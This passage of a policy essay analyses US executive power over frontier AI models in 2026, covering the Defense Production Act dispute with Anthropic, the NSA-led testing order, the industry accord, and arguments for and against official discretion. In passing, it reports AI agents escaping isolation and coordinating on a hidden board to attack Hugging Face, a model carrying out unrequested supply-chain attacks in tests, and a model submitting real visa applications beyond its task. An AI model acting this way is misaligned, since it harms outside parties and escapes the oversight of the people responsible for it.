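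### Could the Act force Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits?

Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have made. The Pentagon might want the existing Claude with the restrictions removed from the contract, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop it refusing certain tasks.

The distinction matters because the Act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company does not make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have claimed that it does. Baker replies that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly but did not. The major questions doctrine also supports Baker's reading, as do the Commerce Department's regulations, which by default let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply.

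On the first demand, the government would argue that Claude without contractual limits is the same product, because the weights and abilities are identical and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no customer a version without them. It could add that the regulations let a company turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. However, Rozenshtein notes that both protections apply only "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so another part of the same executive could remove them. The government could also bypass the priority rules and use the allocation power, which refers to "such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this wording favours the government, though he agrees with Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act and AI, that neither side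 is certain to win.

A demand to retrain Claude is harder to defend, because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government could still try to use the Defense Production Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was claiming a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants powers of compulsion. But Anthropic could also have argued under the First Amendment that choices about how to train a model are a form of expression, and that the government may not force a company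 to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

A legal scholar named Dodge told Courthouse News that either demand would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA". He said that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. An order can be lawful without precedent, especially under a statute this broad, but the lack of precedent meant that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could be sure of the outcome.

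That uncertainty helped the Pentagon. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order within days. He also thought Hegseth might never need to issue a Pentagon order, because a credible threat could be enough. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

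### The supply-chain risk designation

In the end Hegseth did not use the Act. On 27 February Trump announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then posted on X that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. According to the discussion published by Lawfare, he also said that no business with government contracts could do business with Anthropic. One speaker compared this to a secondary boycott. Rozenshtein agreed and called it a sanction.

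Extending the measure to contractors made it far more serious than the loss of a customer. Read literally, it meant that an aircraft manufacturer using Claude to draft catering contracts would have to give up either Claude or its Pentagon work. Deciding that the military should not rely on Claude is not in itself a reason to stop the manufacturer from using it for catering.

Rozenshtein had already noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile. It is odd to exclude a company as a danger when it is so essential that the government must compel its help. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier can be both essential and dangerous, since depending on an unreliable company is what makes it a risk. If Anthropic might object to an operation halfway through, a general has good reason to want different software. This is a fair argument for ending the contract, and perhaps for keeping Claude out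 of weapons systems.

The timing is harder to explain as a response to a security risk. On Tuesday, officials had said the designation would follow if Anthropic refused their terms by Friday. If Claude endangered government systems, signing a new contract would not have made the software safer, except that Anthropic would have lost its right to object. HSF Kramer likewise describes the designation as a response to the company's attempt to limit how the government used its technology. On this evidence, the designation looks more like a penalty for a negotiating position than a technical judgement about a supplier. Anthropic challenged it in court.

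The Pentagon could pursue its wider aim without winning that case. HSF Kramer reports that the government also proposed new contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys for all lawful purposes. A standard term that binds every supplier is less open to favouritism than a designation aimed at one company, because suppliers can read the term in advance and decide whether to bid.

### Executive Order 14409

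The administration took a gentler approach to testing models before release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject in late May 2026, but he abruptly postponed it after the White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

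Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to build the scheme within 60 days. The scheme begins with classified benchmarks that measure a model's skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, consults other officials and decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development.

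If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, to give defenders of critical infrastructure early access. The order doesn't set how long this early access lasts, and it doesn't require a model to reach any particular score before public release.

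The choice of the NSA surprised some observers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it significant that an intelligence agency would take the lead in judging commercial products. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier had proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, run a voluntary test lasting two or three weeks, with objective and publicly disclosed evaluations. Publishing the NSA's secret benchmarks would help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. But while the benchmarks stay secret, a company whose model falls on the unfavourable side of the threshold cannot show that a rival's model belonged there too.

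Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer governs only how officials may read that section. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department therefore did not violate the disclaimer when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later, because it relied on export law.

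### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how the scheme might work in practice. On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do. At the government's request, it would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. In the announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it expected wider availability within weeks. It also said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

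The limited phase seems to have been short. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* records that by mid-July commentators were comparing GPT-5.6 with a new Chinese model on a major coding leaderboard. But the government does not appear to have explained what it tested, what it would have counted as a failure, or why it cleared the wider release.

The contrast with Anthropic may show that cooperation worked, since OpenAI consulted the government before release, accepted a delay and avoided an order. But OpenAI had just watched officials take a competitor's products off the market, so it may have had little choice. Both explanations may be true. Nobody outside the talks knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

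### Voluntary testing or licensing in fact?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to release a product and faces a penalty for releasing it without permission. Order 14409 contains neither rule, which supports calling it "voluntary". So does the fact that leading laboratories were already giving CAISI their models for testing before the order. Ball and Frazier say a company might want to continue because, if it skips the test and criminals then use its model to attack a hospital or an election office, the public will blame the company and Congress may impose something stricter. They also think the administration lacked a clear legal basis for compulsory testing, so a voluntary scheme was the most it could safely create.

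Critics focus on what happens to a company that stays out of the scheme. HSF Kramer puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes a framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Ropes & Gray more cautiously warns that the review windows and lists of trusted partners could become something companies feel obliged to follow. Kessler's July remark about companies that stay outside the scheme gives some support to HSF Kramer's account, and Michael made a similar point more bluntly in October.

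The government also probably doesn't need to threaten anyone. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models of similar quality, one from a developer that has gone through the government's process and one from a developer that has declined. The bank's lawyers remember that Fable 5 disappeared in an evening and advise choosing the first. The second developer loses the sale even though no official has threatened it.

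"Licensing" may be too generous a name for the voluntary scheme. A licence usually lets a company keep selling until the agency gives a reason for revoking it, and the scheme offers no such security. If the government did approve Fable 5 before its release, as the person close to Anthropic told Reuters, passing the test gave the company very little protection.

The order is voluntary, but a large developer's choice after June 2026 is much less so. Smaller companies may be freer, since the scheme covers only models with advanced cyber abilities.

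The joint choice of trusted partners raises a separate worry about favouritism. A cybersecurity firm with early access to the best model can find and fix its clients' weaknesses weeks before its competitors can. If officials struck a firm from the list because its founder had criticised the president, the firm would have no published criteria to cite and might not even know it had been considered. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the scheme would make it hard to detect.

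### The August framework and the White House Accord

The government finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The government has a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. It seems to have less reason to hide the procedure, such as how long a review takes, who can overrule the NSA director, and what a developer may do if it disagrees, because publishing those rules would tell an attacker almost nothing about a model.

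On 29 September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the companies promised to use independent auditors and to work to stop their systems from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

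*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. The Accord has one advantage over the June letter to Anthropic. All six companies made the same public promises, so an official who later punishes one for missing an audit will have to explain why the others escaped punishment.

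### The Super Intelligence Force and the return of the export threat

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it together with Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, and the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

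The charter gives the US AI task force 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But it did plan a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and it told them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

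Michael runs the committee on incident reporting. The day after the meeting he gave an interview to The Information, which published it as *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Stan (2026) summarises the interview in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were and cited past limits on exporting encryption. He added that the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also ruled out Anthropic returning to the Pentagon.

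Michael cited the June order as an example of what the government could do. He said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned of the jailbreak, and that within two hours it was under export controls. His account supports David Sacks's claim that the company had a chance to act first, though Michael belongs to the same administration and has his own quarrel with Anthropic. The account also shows that the company had little time to reproduce the reported flaw, check whether rival models shared it and decide whether to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

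Michael's remarks change the purpose of the power more than its scope. Export law is supposed to control what reaches foreigners, but he described it as a way to deal with companies that do not cooperate, which could include a company in a contract dispute unrelated to foreigners. Giving him both jobs also creates a practical problem, because a laboratory that discovers a jailbreak is meant to report it to the committee he leads, and he has just described a jailbreak as grounds for taking a model away. Some laboratories will report anyway because concealment would look worse if it came out, but others may wait until they have a fix.

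Members of the task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of independent board members "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance. The White House announced no penalty for a company that misses a date, so any response would be up to the officials who already hold the powers in the table.

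## The case for broad executive discretion

One school of legal scholars would give officials more discretion. Their argument, applied to AI, is that a dangerous system can do harm within days, while a statute or regulation takes months. The evidence of whether a system is dangerous is often secret or highly technical, and nobody can describe the next danger well enough to write a rule for it now. Only the executive can move quickly, keep a secret and call on experts. On this view, Congress should give it broad power with few conditions, and voters should judge afterwards how it used that power.

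A reader can accept the early steps of the argument and still reject the conclusion. The evidence is strongest for the claim about speed and weakest for the claim about voters.

### Slow rules and fast models

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, counted the days an agency would need to issue rules for licensing AI models. The White House office that reviews regulations can spend up to 90 days on the draft. Public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and the office can then spend up to 90 more on the final version. The total is 210 to 240 days if the office uses all its time, not counting the months staff spend writing the rule and answering comments. An agency that wants to send developers a standard questionnaire also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher put this at up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 with the last 60-day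 review included.

Models improve a good deal in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, used this measure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and found that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would more than triple while a single rule went through review and comment. A model that can complete longer tasks can carry out more of an attack without help, though it is not necessarily more dangerous.

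The institute's later tests measured dangerous behaviour more directly. In September, The Next Web reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, in simulation and with the filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in the summer, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

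In a real attack between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, and that were supposed to be isolated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done it.

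No legislature or rule-maker could have kept up with the attack. But for most of those nine days, even an official with unlimited power would not have known which company to send an order to. He could have told every laboratory in the country to stop running agents until the source emerged, which would have stopped the right laboratory along with all the innocent ones. Only a very broad power would allow such an order, so the attack gives the case for discretion some support. However, officials in July mainly lacked information. A duty on laboratories to monitor their own agents and report what they find might have helped more than extra authority.

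### Secret facts and unfamiliar dangers

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Posner and Vermeule compared the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008. In both cases, a visible disaster revealed a threat that most people knew little about. Only experts, and perhaps only those with access to secret information, could really understand it. The experts disagreed among themselves and could not explain their views properly even to politicians. Congress responded by giving the executive sweeping new powers.

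AI fits much of this description. A senator cannot easily judge whether a jailbreak is a nuisance or a disaster, and publishing the details for the public to judge might help attackers. A laboratory may also show government testers an unreleased model that it would never describe at a public hearing.

The comparison is weaker on expertise. After September 2001, government agencies held much of the secret information about terrorists, whereas companies hold most of the secret information about AI. Amazon's researchers found the flaw that led to the June order against Anthropic, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. An official who depends on one company for evidence against another knows more than a senator, but perhaps not enough to deserve much deference.

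Unfamiliar dangers provide a stronger argument for discretion. A statute written in 2023 might have covered a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen, but its drafters would probably not have thought of several hundred test agents using their own message board to organise a break-in. The less Congress knows about the next threat, the more it gains by leaving the decision to someone who will know more when the threat arrives. Mark and Scher expect model designs and safety techniques to change faster than an agency can write rules about them, so even good licensing criteria would need frequent revision.

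The possibility of unforeseen dangers is a good reason to let officials decide what counts as a danger and how to respond. It is a much weaker reason to excuse them from explaining themselves, because officials facing such a danger can still write down what they saw and why they acted.

### Who makes the worse mistakes?

Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, argue that government should have wide latitude to adjust policy and liberties in an emergency. They would let it use any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and would keep judges from second-guessing its security policy.

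Posner and Vermeule start from a trade-off between security and liberty. A wasteful government can sometimes make people safer without reducing their freedom, for example by getting two agencies to share a list. They doubt that the United States has many such improvements left to make. Once those run out, every gain in security means giving up some liberty, and someone has to decide how much.

Supporters of broad executive discretion argue that judges should defer to the executive during an emergency. According to a critical review from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, they reason that the executive makes mistakes but no more of them in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts become more likely to strike the wrong balance.

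As summarised, the argument has a gap, because judges can get worse in a crisis and still make fewer mistakes than officials. Suppose officials get four decisions in ten wrong at all times, while judges get one in ten wrong in calm periods and three in ten in a crisis. Judges are still the better choice in the crisis. Posner and Vermeule therefore also need the claim that officials do better than judges during the emergency itself. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, attributes that claim to them. On its account, they hold that the executive is on average more competent in security matters as well as faster, and that even when it goes wrong, there is little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve the result.

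How well a judge can review an executive decision about AI depends on the question. She is badly placed to decide whether a model can hack into a power station, but she doesn't need security expertise to notice that nobody tested a rival's model for the same fault.

In one respect, the trade-off between security and liberty favours discretion more for AI than in the cases Posner and Vermeule had in mind, since a company that cannot sell a product for three weeks has lost far less than a person in detention. But there still seems to be slack in AI policy, meaning room to improve security or liberty without sacrificing the other. Running the same test on a competing model takes the government a little time and restricts nobody's freedom. Access to models can also improve security, because outside researchers use it to find flaws. That was one reason so many cybersecurity specialists objected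 when Fable 5 went offline.

### Voters in place of judges

Posner and Vermeule think politics restrains presidents more than law does, a view they developed at book length in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). Their best example is George W. Bush, who claimed power aggressively after September 2001 and defied existing statutes on torture and surveillance, but went to Congress in the financial crisis and accepted its supremacy. Posner and Vermeule find no legal difference that explains the change. They attribute it partly to the popularity and credibility Bush had lost by then, and partly to the fact that rescuing banks visibly helps some people at the expense of others.

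They borrow the wider theory from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. In their version, legislators and judges know they lack the information and time to respond, so they hand the problem to the executive and hope for the best. The courts don't intervene at first, but reassert themselves once the fear has faded.

Much of this describes what governments do, which does not show that they should do it. Posner and Vermeule reply that reformers have to choose among possible options, and that strict control of the executive in a crisis is not one of them. But in their own example, legislators were slower than the executive and still shaped the outcome. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion in spending power with no judicial review. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of *The Executive Unbound*,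 opens in the White House on 25 September, during the crisis. Days later the House voted the plan down. About two weeks after the original request, Congress passed a new version that gave the Treasury more power than it had sought but added oversight and some judicial review.

Political restraint also works best on decisions that everyone can see. Voters knew that banks were failing and that the government was paying for the rescue, but they may never learn that an official privately asked a laboratory to hold back a model, or that a small developer received a letter and a large one did not. If popularity restrains a president, the restraint is weakest just after an attack, when the public rallies to him and officials know least. A second-term president cannot stand for re-election, although he may still worry about his party.

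Defenders can answer that courts are also weak in that period, so voters may be the only safeguard available, though a poor one. That answer would be persuasive if there were no other way to catch mistakes.

### Holmes and the two nurses

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) describes another way to respond to a crisis. Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, recounts how his daughter lay in a coma after a fall and needed a transfusion. Two nurses hurried in, and one read her blood type from the bag while the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and read both aloud again.

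The nurses knew that delay could kill her, but they still spent seconds following a script. People under pressure focus on one danger and miss another, and they are slow to admit a mistake. A team can also rehearse a rule, which it cannot do with one person's discretion. Holmes concludes that urgency, the usual argument for discretion, is often an argument for rules. NYU Law Magazine quotes his complaint that the Bush administration had gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward".

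Nobody has much practice with rogue AI agents, whereas nurses have given thousands of transfusions. Holmes anticipates this objection by distinguishing urgent threats from novel ones. An urgent and familiar threat calls for a fixed instruction, such as washing one's hands. A novel threat that will last for years leaves time for a rule about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He thinks defenders of executive power blur this distinction, which makes terrorism, a new but lasting problem, seem to need the same split-second reactions as a house fire.

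Defenders of discretion have a strongest reply to him, which is that AI can be urgent and novel at once, as the agents at Hugging Face were. But both of his kinds of rule can still be useful. A fixed instruction might require a laboratory whose agents are attacking outside systems to cut their network connection before it investigates. A rule about deciding might require a second team to reproduce a reported jailbreak, and to try it on the nearest rival models, before anyone orders a product off the market. Such checks would probably take hours or days rather than months. If people were about to die, an official could skip them and explain himself later.

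Holmes thinks a badly designed rule can get in the way of a good one. He cites intensive-care units in Michigan where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months of the introduction of a five-step checklist. A research-protection office then banned the checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent. Someone had to be able to set the bad rule aside, which is a point in favour of discretion, and Holmes accepts that some emergencies need a mixture of rules and discretion.

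He also distinguishes between making a policy and carrying it out. Secrecy and speed may be worth their drawbacks when officials carry out a decision, but he thinks they usually do harm while officials are still working out what the threat is. His argument is therefore strongest against letting an official decide alone and in a hurry that a model is dangerous, and much weaker against allowing a wide choice of remedies after the official has checked.

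### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 American health officials had much of the freedom that this view recommends. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to produce a COVID-19 vaccine, shows what it can achieve. The government bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and used priority orders under the Defense Production Act to get vaccine makers their supplies first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, about seven months after the programme began. The companies deserve part of the credit. Pfizer, which made that vaccine, had an advance order from the government but took no federal money to develop it.

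Vaccine orders left some other patients without their medicine. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of its treatment for thyroid eye disease, because the factory that filled its vials had to make room for vaccines. Officials may well have been right to put vaccines first, but the affected patients had no say in the decision, and a priority order requires no hearing where they could have been heard.

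Mark and Scher draw a different lesson from the programme. It began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and they count it as a case of government reacting only after a disaster. Discretion made the response quick once it started, but it did not make officials start sooner, even though the president already had his emergency powers during those two months.

The FDA's authorisation of hydroxychloroquine shows how discretion can go wrong. In an emergency the agency may authorise an unproven treatment if there is reason to believe that it may work and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. On 28 March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, on little evidence and after President Trump had praised the drug in public. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work and could harm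 the heart.

Defenders of discretion can fairly say that the government corrected its mistake quickly, in eleven weeks. But the correction relied on evidence from clinical trials, which follow strict protocols and continued while the authorisation was in force. An order that takes an AI model offline may stop researchers from running the tests that would show whether the order was necessary.

The FDA used the same emergency power more carefully for the vaccines. In June 2020 it said a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and in October it asked companies for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. The wait delayed the vaccines during a deadly winter, but the companies knew the standard before their results came in, and officials would have found it hard to authorize a favoured product that missed it. The decisions were still quick by any normal measure, which suggests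 that an agency can publish its test in advance and act fast, at least when it knows what kind of product is coming.

### Proposals to loosen procedure for AI

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing and a system for classifying dangerous AI research from notice and comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. They do not trust the existing exceptions to be enough, because judges read the good-cause exception narrowly and their rulings are hard to predict. An appeals court in Washington accepted a security rule on pilots' licences that officials had issued without prior comment in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it. But a district court held that the health agency had misused the exception when it required masks on public transport during the pandemic, and blocked the rule.

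The exemption from public comment would make it harder for outside engineers to catch a faulty test before the agency suspends anyone's model. An agency could still get some of the benefit of their review by issuing the rule at once and taking comments afterwards.

In other ways Mark and Scher ask for much less than Posner and Vermeule. They want Congress to grant the licensing power explicitly, because they doubt that the Defense Production Act or any other existing law would support it. The licensing agency would write its rules quickly but would then have to follow them. Mark and Scher also expect a licensing scheme to need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, with the government bearing the burden of justifying a refusal.

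*The White House* (2024), a chapter by the think tank Center for American Progress and the legal group Governing for Impact, suggests several existing emergency statutes that the president might use against a dangerous AI system. During a national emergency, the Communications Act allows him to suspend or amend the rules for devices that emit radio signals, including smartphones. He can also speed up federal contracts if a particular supplier could help fight the system.

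IEEPA covers only threats that come largely from abroad. In its most ambitious suggestion, the chapter proposes that officials explore whether an American model could qualify because it was trained or runs on foreign-made chips. If that were enough, the foreign requirement would exclude very few powerful models, since American developers depend heavily on chips made in Taiwan. This reading would also confuse where the equipment comes from with where the threat comes from. Ball and Frazier's doubts about stretching IEEPA seem to apply here too.

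The Center for American Progress says these ideas need further vetting. It wants the National Security Council to describe possible AI emergencies in advance, set the criteria for acting and draft a response plan. Government lawyers would publish an opinion on whether the planned responses were legal, and the White House would share its plans with Congress and the public where possible. This is close to what Holmes recommends. But the statutes do not require any of this, so a later president could use the same emergency powers without the plan.

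## The case against giving the executive more discretion

People with little else in common oppose giving officials more discretion over AI. They include free-market think tanks, a law professor who thinks the big AI laboratories already have too much influence, and an engineer whose company had used an earlier Anthropic model to find bugs in its software. They mostly accept that an official can act faster than Congress, but they worry about what else he can do with a power he doesn't have to explain, and about how companies will behave once they know he has it.

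### Orders that nobody can compare

Outsiders cannot check whether an unexplained order is consistent, because they don't know why it covers one model and not another. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute that show the difficulty. In a simulated multi-step attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. A gap that small could easily be luck. A rule against any model that completed the simulation once would have covered both, while a rule requiring five successes would have covered neither. Mythos Preview was an earlier model than the ones the government restricted in June, so the figures do not prove that Mythos 5 and its rivals were equally close. But without a published threshold, nobody outside government can say which of them qualified for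 restriction.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that the reported jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.5, and that a real security rule would have covered both Anthropic and OpenAI. R Street treats the claim about the jailbreak as settled, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying the same thing and the government has released no tests of its own.

Officials have two good replies: describing a working jailbreak helps attackers, and the first order under any standard will look like special treatment because some company has to be first. Neither reply justifies complete silence. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. The government could give the sensitive details to the company and to a reviewer with a security clearance, and publish the rest. The second reply also holds only until the agency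 has had time to test the rivals. After that, if no second company has received a letter, the agency should be able to explain why.

If the executive does not disclose its reasons, a judge can still consider whether the statute covers what the official did, but with much less information. The libertarian Cato Institute therefore overstated the problem in October 2026 when it claimed that a company in this position cannot turn to the courts at all.

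### Critics, friends and later presidents

The same silence makes it easier to punish a critic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, raised this suspicion about the June order. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls that protect national security, and that it was openly hostile to Anthropic. The contrast between those decisions and the June order is a reason to ask questions, but it cannot show what Lutnick was thinking.

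Discretion can also give companies a reason to pay for favourable treatment. Suppose a lobbyist tells a developer that the president would notice a donation to his library. The donation would gain the developer very little if a statute took every model above a certain test score offline for review. But if one official decided case by case, it might keep the main competitor's models off the market for three weeks.

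Companies buy favours from legislatures as well as from the executive, as defenders of discretion can point out. But competitors can read a favour written into a statute, and it usually needs the votes of several hundred legislators who want different things. An official can favour a company by not sending it an enforcement letter, which leaves almost no trace.

R Street also worries that the June order has become a "standing policy tool" that any later administration could use against any laboratory that becomes inconvenient. Its concern is with the method, which remains available even though the order lasted only eighteen days, a short time for an emergency measure. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, no court rejected his reading of the law, and the next president will inherit that reading and have different opponents.

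### Heath's Chokepoint State

The law professor J. Benton Heath thinks that the largest companies may not much mind broad executive discretion. His essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how a powerful state can exploit its control over a point that others must pass through, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs domestically in this way. It finds the points that control access to goods, money or information, and uses them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

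Heath compares AI policy with the export controls on advanced chips and with the Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal funding if they accepted new obligations. In AI, the privilege is early access to the best models. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026, lets developers and officials choose the "trusted partners" who get a model first. They can reward a cybersecurity firm by including it, or punish one by leaving it out without having to announce anything. The companies and officials also write the rules, since the order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Heath notes that early access has no set end, so a model could in principle stay restricted to trusted partners indefinitely.

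Heath reports that within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman had pointed out that the order contained no criteria for choosing partners, and was urging companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. The advice was sensible, but it amounted to telling companies to court officials.

He also claims, more ambitiously, that a large firm may prefer this arrangement to a general statute, which would bind it on the same terms as everyone else. Under discretion, a firm confident of its influence can shape each decision, draw on the government's authority, and exclude smaller competitors.

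AI firms have themselves expressed openness to regulation. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an open letter in June asking for more regulation to block unsafe releases. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in a remark Heath quotes, that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. All six companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

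Heath answers that a mandatory version of the scheme would only lock in the advantages of those who designed it. He may be right, but then his theory fits both companies that ask for a law and companies that avoid one, so neither behaviour can count as evidence against it. Heath would expect Anthropic to want a statute, because it had lost its Pentagon work months before Amodei's letter and could hardly be confident of its influence. OpenAI is harder for him to explain, because it still wanted mandatory tests even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly endorsed the June order.

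Commercial interest may account for some of this. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the laboratories' safety views are genuine, but that the laboratories lack secure advantages over cheaper rivals. A September report from Mozilla put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Mandatory tests that a small developer cannot afford would slow those rivals down. Companies give up nothing by signing an accord that says a law "may make sense", so a better test of Heath's claim would be whether a company in favour with the White House spends money lobbying for published criteria and a right of appeal that its competitors could use too. Heath has explained well why companies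 court officials, but has not shown that they prefer discretion to a statute.

### What companies will stop reporting

Discretion may also make companies less willing to report problems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a problem that Anthropic found in its own tests and reported to the government in October 2026. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over the summer it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

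The president's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to report and fix such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the firms. Stan reports that the task force's leaders also said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Developers' reports go to Emil Michael's committee, and Michael soon threatened uncooperative companies with export controls.

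Hoefer points out that a candid report is useful to prosecutors and plaintiffs, because it records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. If an official can take a product off the market at his own discretion, the company also has to guess how he will respond to the report.

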